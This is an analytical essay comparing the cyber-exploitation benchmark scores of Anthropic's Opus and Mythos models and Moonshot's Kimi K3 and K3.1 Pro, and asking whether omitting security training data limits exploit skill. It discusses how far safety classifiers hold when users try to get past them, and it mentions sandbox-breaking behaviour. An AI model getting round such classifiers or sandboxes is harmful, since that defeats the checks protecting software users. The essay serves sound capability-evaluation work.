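At first sight, these results look like differential reduction. Opus 4.8 is 11% behind Mythos Preview at software engineering and 88% behind at finishing a Firefox exploit. It does nearly as well as Mythos Preview on CyberGym, where reproducing a known flaw is enough, so the gap appears to widen as tasks move from causing crashes towards building attacks.

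The OSS-Fuzz results show more precisely where Opus 4.8 falls behind Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 found a crash on about half as many targets. Where it did find a crash, it got at least as far as writing outside the permitted memory on 47% of targets, compared with about 41% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was therefore no worse at that early step, although the score depends partly on which bugs each model found. Mythos Preview went beyond that step on 23 targets, and Opus 4.8 did so on one.

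Computer use is harder to compare. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating ordinary desktop software, Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% and Opus 4.7 scored 82.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, so neither Opus model shows any sign of damage by that comparison. Anthropic's summary table has no column for Mythos Preview. An older score for it would not be a fair comparison, because Anthropic has since fixed a bug in a zoom tool and allowed longer responses, which changed Opus 4.7's score.

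In outside testing on AISI's expert tasks, Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%, which is 20 percentage points below Mythos Preview but less than four points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 52.4%. If training had drastically reduced Opus 4.7's cyber ability, it would probably have been further behind GPT-5.4. Small differences on this test don't mean much, because AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview in April, more than four points above its later figure for a model of the same name.

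The classifiers matter much more to ordinary users than any of these gaps. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8's CyberGym score fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, and both Opus models scored zero on Firefox. A weaker underlying model matters mainly when someone gets past the classifiers.

### How much of the gap general ability could explain

Mythos Preview is a poor stand-in for a version of Opus 4.8 trained on cyber tasks. Anthropic charged five times as much per token for it as for Opus 4.8, which suggests that it is a considerably larger model, though price is only a rough guide to size. Anthropic also ranks the Mythos class above Opus in general intelligence, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.8, prepares Mythos-class models for all customers*.

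If Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, then the lack of such training cannot explain the difference between that model and Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's statements about the two models may not mean quite the same thing. Anthropic could have included some security exercises in a broad set of coding tasks for Mythos Preview without aiming to make it good at hacking, while "intentionally avoided" suggests that it screened such exercises out for Opus 4.8. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell without a description of either training mix.

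Opus 4.6, which came before the first announced attempt to reduce cyber ability, was just as far behind Mythos Preview. *Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives success rates on the Firefox test, counting partial success, of 84% for Mythos Preview and 15.2% for Opus 4.6. On ExploitGym, Cheng and colleagues counted 157 exploits of the intended flaw by Mythos Preview and 15 by Opus 4.6.

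An 11% difference in coding could go with an 88% difference in exploits, because a full exploit requires a long series of steps and one failure is enough to ruin it. If an exploit took 20 equally hard steps, a difference of about ten percentage points in the success rate per step would be enough to produce the whole Firefox gap. A model that succeeded at each step 98.3% of the time would finish about 71% of exploits, and one that succeeded 88.6% of the time would finish about 9%.

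The improvement from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 allows a rough check with real scores. SWE-bench Pro rose by 4.9 points between them, and the odds of a full Firefox exploit (successes divided by failures) rose from 0.012 to 0.096, or about eightfold. Mythos Preview is another 8.6 points ahead on SWE-bench Pro. If the odds kept growing at the same rate per point, then:

predicted odds = 0.096 × 7.9^(8.6 ÷ 4.9) ≈ 3.7

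predicted success rate = 3.7 ÷ (1 + 3.7) ≈ 79%

Mythos Preview's actual rate was 70.8%. On this estimate, general ability explains the entire gap, and the missing practice explains none of it. But the estimate is fragile because Opus 4.7 produced only three full exploits in 250 trials. If it had produced seven, the prediction would drop to about 45%. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic treated both Opus models alike, which may be false.

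Results differ on other tests. The same method predicts about 87% for Mythos Preview on CyberGym, a little above its real score. On ExploitBench, a straight-line extension of the trend predicts 7.8 flags, but Mythos Preview earned 9.55. OSS-Fuzz fits the trend worst, because Opus 4.8 did no better there than Opus 4.7 despite being a better programmer, and Mythos Preview did far better than both. If leaving out cyber tasks held Opus 4.8 back on any test, it was most likely OSS-Fuzz, but a larger model could also be better at searching unfamiliar code without hints.

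### Opus 4.6 as a baseline

Opus 4.6 is a better baseline for Opus 4.7 than Mythos Preview is, since it belongs to the same line and sold at the same price. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to Noqta's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.7 with Record 64.3% SWE-bench Pro Score* (2026). On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce vulnerabilities, Anthropic's launch chart shows a slight fall, from 73.8% to 73.1%. A large gain in coding with no gain in reproducing vulnerabilities is the best public sign that Anthropic's experiment had an effect.

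The fall in CyberGym score from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is still a weak sign. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave Opus 4.6 a score of about 67%. The later figure for the same model is about seven points higher, most likely because the test set-up changed, and that difference is ten times the fall between the two models. Opus 4.7 also did better than Opus 4.6 on the Firefox test, achieving at least register control in 35.2% of trials, more than double the 15.2% reported for Opus 4.6.

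Opus 4.7 could still carry out some kinds of attack. Cheng and colleagues tested models on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, using 12 real thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. Only Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited one called Truebit. Attacks on smart contracts usually depend on mistakes in a program's logic and require little knowledge of memory layouts, so this skill may come more directly from ordinary coding. A reduction aimed at memory-corruption exploits could easily have left it intact.

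Anthropic published no matched comparison for either Opus model. Because the company describes the measure as leaving out tasks, it may not need to train a second Opus 4.8 from the beginning to make one. It could take a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, train one branch with hacking tasks and one without, and test both on the same coding, computer-use and exploit benchmarks. Even a shortened version of that training would show whether the branches' scores diverge. A relearning test, which would train the finished Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, would take less compute. If the model's Firefox score rose sharply towards 70% while its coding score stayed the same, missing practice would be a good explanation for its gap with Mythos Preview. If the Firefox score barely moved, the gap would more likely exist because Opus 4.8 is a smaller and less capable model.

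## Claude Opus 5 and 5.5: whether the gap survives better general capability

Opus 4.8's weak exploit scores were hard to interpret because Mythos Preview was also better at most other things. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July 2026, allows a fairer comparison. Anthropic again left cyber tasks out of the training, but the model was roughly as good as the company's best in most other kinds of work. Anthropic offered that best model to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5, and to everyone else as Claude Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards.

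Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into one index of general capability. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz gives the index as 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored about the same at finding flaws, but Mythos 5 was clearly better at exploiting them. If general capability alone determined how well a model attacks, the two should have scored about the same on every cyber test.

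### Coding and computer use

Anthropic reports that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a set of difficult software engineering tasks, and outscored every other model. On CursorBench, another coding test, it came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score at half the cost per task. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, it led at every level of spending and beat Fable 5's best result for just over a third of the cost. Opus 5 was ahead on eight of the 13 benchmarks on which Anthropic compared the two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026).

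These comparisons may slightly favor Opus 5. In the Frontier-Bench runs, Opus 4.8 took over whenever a safety classifier blocked a request. Fable 5's classifiers block far more than Opus 5's, so the weaker Opus 4.8 probably did more of the work in Fable 5's runs. But that can't explain why Opus 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8.

If leaving out hacking practice damages any ordinary skill, it most likely damages low-level programming, which deals directly with memory and processor instructions. Anthropic ran two tests of this skill while checking whether its models could automate AI research. One was to speed up a kernel, a small routine that does a program's heavy calculation. Opus 5 made it 449 times faster and Mythos 5 made it 431 times faster. The other was to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. Opus 5 passed 80.9% of the complex tests,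 compared with 85.3% for Mythos 5 and 70.4% for Opus 4.7. Any damage to low-level programming was therefore small. Without a matched comparison, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether practising hacking would have made Opus 5 a slightly better programmer.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The scores below come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 and were measured with safeguards off. The last column shows how far Opus 5 scores below Mythos 5, as a share of Mythos 5's score.

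| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Shortfall of Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 1% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 69% |
| Firefox 147, register control or better | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 3% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 41% |
| ExploitBench, average flags out of 16 (with reminders to continue) | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 6% |
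| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 25% |
| CyScenarioBench | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 28% |

Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on every line, often by a lot. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's researchers described escaping the sandbox of Chrome's V8 engine as a "capability cliff" that only Mythos Preview had got past. Opus 4.8 wrote a complete V8 exploit in 2 of 410 runs, and Opus 5 did so in 99. A model can evidently learn to write full exploits for a modern browser engine without its developer deliberately training it to hack.

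Opus 5 had nearly caught up with Mythos 5 at the early stages of an attack but was still well behind at the last one. The Firefox test shows this most clearly because it scores both stages in the same trials. Mythos 5 gained at least control of a processor register in 225 trials and finished the exploit in 221 of them (98%). Opus 5 got that far in 218 trials and finished the exploit in 131 (60%). Opus 4.8 finished 13%.

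The size of Opus 5's shortfall at exploitation is less certain. Anthropic's launch post illustrates it with OSS-Fuzz, where the gap is widest, but one model succeeded on only 4 of about 830 targets and the other on 13. Two equally capable models would differ by this much about 5% of the time. The shortfall was 25% on ExploitBench and 41% on the Firefox test, both of which recorded far more successes. Those are still substantial gaps for a model that was at least as good at coding.

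OSS-Fuzz may also make Opus 5 and Mythos 5 look more equal at finding flaws than they are. Mythos Preview found a flaw in 76.7% of targets, Opus 5 in 79.4% and Mythos 5 in 80.0%. Anthropic later reported 78.7% for Mythos 5.1, an improved version released in September, even though it fully exploited more targets than any of the others. The test is therefore probably near its limit as a measure of discovery. Many of the remaining programs may contain no flaw that a model can reach through the input the test allows. OSS-Fuzz can show that Opus 5 finds the easier flaws about as well as Mythos 5, but it provides little evidence about how they compare on harder ones.

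### Why exploitation lagged

General capability explains less of Opus 5's shortfall in exploitation than it did of Opus 4.8's. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* gives Mythos Preview 158.3 on Anthropic's index, about four points below Opus 5. Yet Mythos Preview completed 70.8% of the Firefox exploits and fully exploited 12 OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 52.4% and 4 for Opus 5. Based on the trend from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a model as generally capable as Mythos Preview would be expected to complete nearly 80% of the Firefox exploits. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on the index but fell well short of that rate, so something other than general capability probably held it back.

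The index is only a rough guide, because Anthropic recalculates it with each release and based the Mythos Preview figure on a small subset of the data. The ExploitBench results also fit the general-capability explanation better. Without reminders to continue, Opus 5 averaged 9.62 flags, and Mythos Preview had averaged 9.55.

A lack of practice would explain the pattern well. Opus 5 must have practised debugging a great deal, which helps it find bugs, but ordinary programming gives little practice at manipulating memory layouts. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic framed the gap as deliberate, but in its launch post Anthropic mentions the missing cyber training and the weaker exploitation in the same passage without claiming that one caused the other.

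The explanation also depends on which tasks Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on, which is as unclear as it was for Mythos Preview. The cyber chapter of the Mythos 5.1 card does not state whether Anthropic trained that model on cyber tasks.

Mowshowitz thinks lack of practice explains part of the gap and suspects model size also matters. In his view, increasing a model's size helps more with the most complex and dangerous tasks than with everyday ones. A smaller model could therefore match a larger one on most office and programming work but still be unable to string many exploits together. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 5, which is consistent with it being a larger model.

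On ExploitGym, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours per task but, as Mowshowitz points out, fell behind when they had six. If Opus 5 had merely been slower, the extra time should have helped it catch up. That it fell behind suggests that it either lacked some of the necessary techniques or lost track of what it was doing in long attempts. Giving up too early was probably not the main problem, because reminding Opus 5 to continue on ExploitBench raised its average only from 9.62 flags to 10.14.

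A gap that widens with time means that paying for longer runs would not let an attacker substitute Opus 5 for Mythos 5.

### Attacks on whole networks

AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks, and it did about as well as the Mythos models. It completed The Last Ones, the attack on a corporate network, in 8 of 10 attempts. No model had completed Doing Life, a similar network with basic protections. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model had, although it completed fewer steps on average. On Cooling Tower, the industrial range, it got further on average than Mythos 5 but not as far as Mythos Preview, which was still the only model to have finished that range.

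These results make sense because a model can get through much of AISI's ranges by noticing outdated software and reused passwords, remembering what it has already tried, and persisting for a long time. Opus 5 could learn these skills from ordinary programming and computer use. Skill at writing browser exploits does not seem to determine how well a model does on the ranges, since Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview on the Firefox test but did worse on Cooling Tower.

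AISI concluded that Opus 5 could attack a small company's network if the security was weak and the attacker already had access. The access condition matters because the ranges skip the break-in, the stage where an attacker would be most likely to need a new exploit.

On CyScenarioBench, the other test of long operations, Opus 5 scored 33.7% and Mythos 5 scored 47.0%. Opus 5 may have scored lower because the benchmark's responsive monitoring forces a model to recover from more setbacks. But the benchmark has only nine challenges, so the gap amounts to little more than one challenge, too little to conclude much from.

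ExploitBench has almost the opposite weakness to AISI's ranges. David Brumley, one of its creators, stressed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) that Chrome is a sophisticated target that experts have audited for years, and that the results might not carry over to a web application. The Decoder notes that the benchmark also does not test whether a model can turn an exploit into a complete attack on a real victim.

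A model's weaker exploitation skills would therefore give the most protection to well-maintained software that an attacker can't enter without a new exploit. They would do little to protect a company with old servers and shared passwords once an attacker had got in.

### Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5

Mowshowitz wrote about Opus 5, "Staying Opus-sized and not training on cyber won't work for long." Anthropic's next Opus model appeared 60 days after Opus 5 and did not have the gap.

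Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, wrote complete exploits in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs and 98.0% of Firefox trials, and fully exploited 17 OSS-Fuzz targets. Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September and, according to Anthropic, met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card.

On Anthropic's scale, this is still the lower of two levels of cyber risk. A model at the lower level can help with known attack techniques but needs people to complete large operations. A model at the higher level could run such operations alone and develop new offensive methods. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to the higher level, and saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop new offensive capabilities.

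It is unclear whether Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training. The summary of cyber results in the Opus 5 card opens with a statement that Anthropic had not specifically trained the model for cyber tasks, but the corresponding summary for Opus 5.5 contains no such statement.

Whether Opus 5.5 practiced hacking in training matters a lot for judging the method. If it didn't, general progress was enough to erase the gap within one generation, and leaving out cyber tasks will do little to restrain later models. If it did, the omission had probably limited Opus 5's hacking ability, and the jump would resemble a quick recovery in a relearning test.

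There is some reason to suspect that Anthropic changed the training. Opus 5 was about equal to Fable 5 in general work but lagged behind Mythos 5 at exploitation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as equal to Fable 5.1 on most work, but Opus 5.5 did not lag behind its Mythos counterpart at exploitation. Both Opus models were in about the same position relative to their Mythos counterparts in general capability, so general capability can't explain why only Opus 5 lagged at exploitation.

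But Opus 5.5 also improved at long tasks. In Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), an early tester describes leaving it to work unattended across six code repositories for more than 18 hours. If Opus 5 fell behind in six-hour ExploitGym runs because it lost track of long attempts, that improvement could have closed the gap without any hacking practice. There is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

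Model size looks less important for exploitation than it did in July. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, down from $5 for Opus 5, so it is unlikely to be much larger. A relatively cheap model can evidently exploit vulnerabilities at a level that Anthropic had restricted to vetted customers three weeks earlier.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, from a cheaper line, followed on 28 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) rates the model's cyber capabilities as comparable to those of Opus 5, at less than half the price per token. The previous Sonnet model, Sonnet 5, had been far behind, completing no exploits on ExploitBench and scoring 3.3% on CyScenarioBench.

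Coding improved as abruptly as cyber skill from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line tasks, Sonnet's score rose from 10.3% to 70.6%. Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, according to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*. Sonnet 5.5 thus did slightly better than Opus 5.5 at command-line work, even though Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5's cyber skill about one Opus generation lower.

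Anthropic launched both new models with the kind of cyber safeguards it had developed for its most capable ones. When it tested its models as coding and computer-use agents without the extra protections it applies to customers, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Opus 5.5 doesn't lack the skill for cyberattacks or have a strong tendency to refuse, so its safety against deliberate misuse depends mainly on the classifiers.

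### Whether the delay helps defenders

Opus 5 equalled Mythos Preview's average on ExploitBench 108 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it still produced fewer full exploits in the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests. Opus 5.5 arrived 168 days after Mythos Preview and at least equalled Mythos 5.1, which had beaten Mythos Preview on all three tests. The Opus line therefore took between three and a half and five and a half months to reach Mythos Preview's level of exploitation. Leaving cyber tasks out of training can account for only part of that delay, because a cheaper model trained extensively on them would also have needed some time to catch up.

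A delay of a few months could still be useful. Mowshowitz argues that it gives defenders more access to a relatively better tool. Anthropic let any customer use Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities, and expected the model's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Looser classifiers were easier to justify because anyone who got past them would have a model less able to turn those vulnerabilities into attacks. When the gap closed with Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept the same policy but temporarily set the classifiers more cautiously, which blocked more harmless work by ordinary programmers.

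The delay also seems to have had little downside. Opus 5 led most of the coding and computer-use comparisons that Anthropic published, so whatever practice it missed did not make it uncompetitive. A developer may reasonably prefer a few months of weaker exploitation to no delay at all.

Defenders' gain depends on how many flaws they can fix in the time available. Mozilla's experience is encouraging. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Those flaws would already be fixed if someone later used a stronger model to attack Firefox.

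There are still flaws left to find, though. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1. Defenders who fixed everything one model could find were safer against that model, but had more flaws to fix when the next one was released.

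The November release also shows that models can still differ at discovery. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and missed about 190, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3% and missed about 340. Some of this may be memory, since published flaws can appear in a model's training text. But an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. The near-tie between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz was probably due in part to a limit of the test.

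A patch protects only the users who install it, and attackers can use it to work out how to attack everyone else. On ExploitBench, where the model gets the patch, Opus 5 fully succeeded in 24% of its runs. Brumley estimates that Mythos Preview can exploit a publicly known Chrome flaw about half the time. A browser that updates itself within days is exposed only briefly, but a hospital or factory may run old software for years. For them, many newly discovered and patched flaws could increase the danger for a while, and limiting models' ability to exploit flaws would be most valuable during that period.

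Anthropic's answer is to add its strongest models to security tools that such organisations already have. The company argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that this is the fastest way to reach the teams that protect hospitals, utilities and financial systems. It would help those teams find and respond to attacks even where they can't replace the software quickly.

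Other developers can shorten the delay by releasing models that are good at developing exploits. In the original ExploitGym results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited the intended flaw 120 times, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview, but it led on the Linux kernel by 22 to 12. GPT-5.5 was on general sale, which Brumley pointed out would let more people use it to develop exploits. OpenAI's filters block most such requests, but anyone who got past them in the spring had little reason to wait for an Opus model to improve.

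## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing cyber material from an open-weight model

Anthropic never published scores for a version of Opus that had practised cyber tasks. Moonshot published a comparison of this kind for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can now download. The model was developed from Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, eight days before Claude Opus 5.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters and says it trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But K3 was good at low-level programming. In Moonshot's test of speeding up routines for graphics chips, it was competitive with Fable 5 and well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. It also wrote a working compiler for such chips from scratch.

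### Kimi K3 on the government tests

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together before its weights were public. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well behind the leading US models at cyberattack. On ExploitBench's 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the most capable models did so on 20 flaws on average. K3 still scored 32% overall, above the 24% of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks.

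On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. Reaching step 17 is probably less than half the work. According to TechInformed, the steps start with reconnaissance and attacks on web pages and end with reverse engineering, tampering with the company's software build system and stealing data, and the later ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%.

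K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. The testers had to switch off the US models' safeguards to get a fair comparison, but not K3's.

The two institutes could run only a selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone. Irregular, which ran its own copy of the model, saw more skill at exploitation than one would expect from the zero out of 41. K3 solved several short tasks involving browser exploitation and memory corruption, often by adapting publicly known techniques, but it produced no verified result in open-ended research on real targets. Irregular thinks K3 lacked reliability over long operations more than it lacked basic security knowledge. It evidently could not finish the long series of steps needed to exploit a modern browser engine.

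### Did blocked answers hold K3 back?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation for K3's uneven abilities. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, a practice called distillation. Fable's classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so its answers, collected in bulk, would contain a lot of good programming and very few exploits. If Moonshot trained K3 on those answers, the classifiers would have unintentionally filtered its training data, and K3 could have become a strong programmer without learning to write exploits.

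Moonshot instead attributes K3's strength to changes in the model's architecture and better training methods and data, which it says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes posted on Hugging Face about Moonshot's technical report, also describes distillation, but from Moonshot's own models. The company trained specialised versions of K3 with reinforcement learning, then used them as teachers for a single model. This doesn't rule out that the worked examples K3 learned from earlier in training included Fable's answers.

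The results for Claude Opus 4.8 give good reason to doubt that the hypothesis is needed. Opus 4.8 wrote complete V8 exploits in only 2 of 410 runs. At that rate, it would have had about an 80% chance of scoring zero in 41 runs, as K3 did. Blocked answers can't explain Opus 4.8's weakness, because it is Anthropic's own model. Both models may have had too little practice at exploitation, or have been slightly too weak to complete all the steps. Training on Fable's filtered answers is only one possible cause of too little practice.

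A developer could test the hypothesis directly by training two copies of one model on Fable's answers. The first copy would train on answers collected with the classifiers on, and the second on the same amount of material collected with them off, including exploit work. If both copies became equally good at programming but only the second became good at exploitation, blocked answers would be a plausible explanation for K3. Anthropic is in the best position to run this experiment, because outsiders can't easily collect the unfiltered answers.

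The first copy might also get better at attack. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats protecting the exact reasoning traces of the company's models, the step-by-step working behind their answers, as important for cyber safety. A trace of a model debugging a large program could teach habits that also help with writing exploits, even if the program has nothing to do with security. If so, blocking requests for exploits alone would not keep the skill out of a distilled model.

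### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the announcement, the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up the training. The company looked for the cause and found security-related content in its general mid-training data and security tasks among its reinforcement learning environments.

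Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That may be true, but The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes the tasks as vulnerability research, and a model rewarded for such tasks is being trained in part of an attacker's job, whatever its developer intended. The tasks could have been included by accident, because a developer that builds a very large set of programming exercises from public code will pick up some security bugs along with the others.

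For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. Leaving out the security practice tasks resembles what Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, but filtering the mid-training data goes further than anything Anthropic has described for that model.

Neither measure affects pretraining, so K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned about attacks from the web.

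It is also unclear how Moonshot could filter the mid-training data of a model that started out as K3, since K3 should already have been through mid-training. The company may have gone back to an earlier copy of K3 or given K3 another round of mid-training. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese report on the release, notes that Moonshot replaced some of K3's attention layers, the parts that relate distant pieces of text to one another, with a kind that needs less compute. A model usually needs more training on ordinary text after a change like that. If the filter applied only to this later round, it kept out new cyber material but did not remove what K3 had learned in its original mid-training.

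### A difference of perhaps two tasks

Moonshot measured the effect with xdev-bench-hard, its own test of exploit development. The model must exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser, with the usual defences switched on. It gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and succeeds if it achieves arbitrary code execution within three attempts.

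Most of the scores below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The score for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, comes from IT之家. Moonshot ran the test itself. The last column is inferred from the percentages.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
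| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The removals lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, which is 10.5% of the cyber score by the formula for loss. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3, so the removals cancelled about a sixth of the gain. The same small change doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker with the released model can still expect a working exploit for about four in five flaws of this kind.

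The test probably has 21 tasks, because all five scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, and the only other totals below 200 that fit are multiples of 21. If so, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differ by only two tasks.

A two-task difference could easily be luck. If the released version failed two tasks that the other version solved, and did equally well on the rest, chance alone would make both results favour the same version half the time. With 42 tasks, the next total that fits, the difference would be four tasks, which would still arise by chance at least one time in eight. The rise from K3's 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to be explained by chance.

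The difference also looks smaller with three attempts than it would with one. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a score of 81.0% within three attempts would mean a success rate of about 43% per attempt, and 90.5% would mean about 54%. The removals would then have reduced the model's success rate per attempt by about a fifth. On the same assumptions, a fourth attempt would raise the released version's score to 89%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so an extra attempt would probably help less, but an attacker could still make up for part of the loss by trying again.

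### Why the comparison is still worth having

K3.1 Pro's exploit score is 48 points higher than K3's, but the two models also differ in the amount of reinforcement learning, the attention layers and probably much else, so the rise doesn't show that removing cyber data makes models better at hacking. Moonshot's matched comparison removes most of these alternative explanations. The remaining problem is luck, which a larger test could deal with, though it couldn't fix a comparison between unrelated models.

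It is less certain how closely the two versions match. Maier describes the unrestricted one as a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) trained without the data removal. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* calls it "a similar version". If Moonshot saved that copy before training had finished, the removals could have had a larger effect than the scores suggest. It is also unclear whether the company replaced the deleted tasks with other coding tasks or trained on fewer.

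However, there are good reasons to expect a small effect, since the pretraining data and all the coding practice were still there. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot's team attributed the cyber gains to better coding data in general. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of cyber skill without stopping it. The scores fit that view, but they would look the same if the filter had missed a lot of security material, and Moonshot has not shown how much it missed.

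The jump from K3 to K3.1 Pro also counts somewhat against the idea that blocked answers had held K3 back. If K3's main problem had been a shortage of exploit material, further training without it should not have helped nearly so much. The filter may have leaked, though, and the flaws in Moonshot's test may be easier to exploit than those in V8. But K3.1 Pro also scored 74.7% on ExploitBench in Moonshot's tests, compared with K3's 32% in the government ones. Different testers can get different scores from the same model, but a 40-point gap is probably too large to explain that way.

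### Whether the model lost any coding skill

Moonshot published no coding scores for the unrestricted version. The loss on cyber tests is 10.5%, but nobody outside the company can calculate the differential reduction without knowing the loss on coding and computer-use tests. Measuring that loss should have taken little extra work, because Moonshot had already trained both versions.

The released model's scores suggest that any loss was modest. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On the computer-use test OSWorld V2.1 it scored 79.6%, compared with 81.8% for Opus 5.5 and 75.8% for Astra. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. Most of these figures are Moonshot's own, and Maier points out that the company took its competitors' scores from a mixture of sources.

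Results from real users' sessions are consistent with this. IT之家 reports that Agent Arena, which ranks AI agents by their performance in such sessions, put K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and 13th overall. K3 was well below average in how reliably it ran command-line instructions, while K3.1 Pro was the most reliable of any open model.

K3.1 Pro did much worse on Program Bench, another coding test, scoring 31.5% against 65.0% for Opus 5.5. The removals may have caused this, but DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 scored even lower, so the weakness is more likely one that Chinese open models share. K3.1 Pro's competitive score on Terminal-Bench doesn't rule out damage, because the removals would still have done real harm to coding if the unrestricted version had scored 75%.

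### "The absolute frontier"

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open weights help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that cyber capability should spread gradually.

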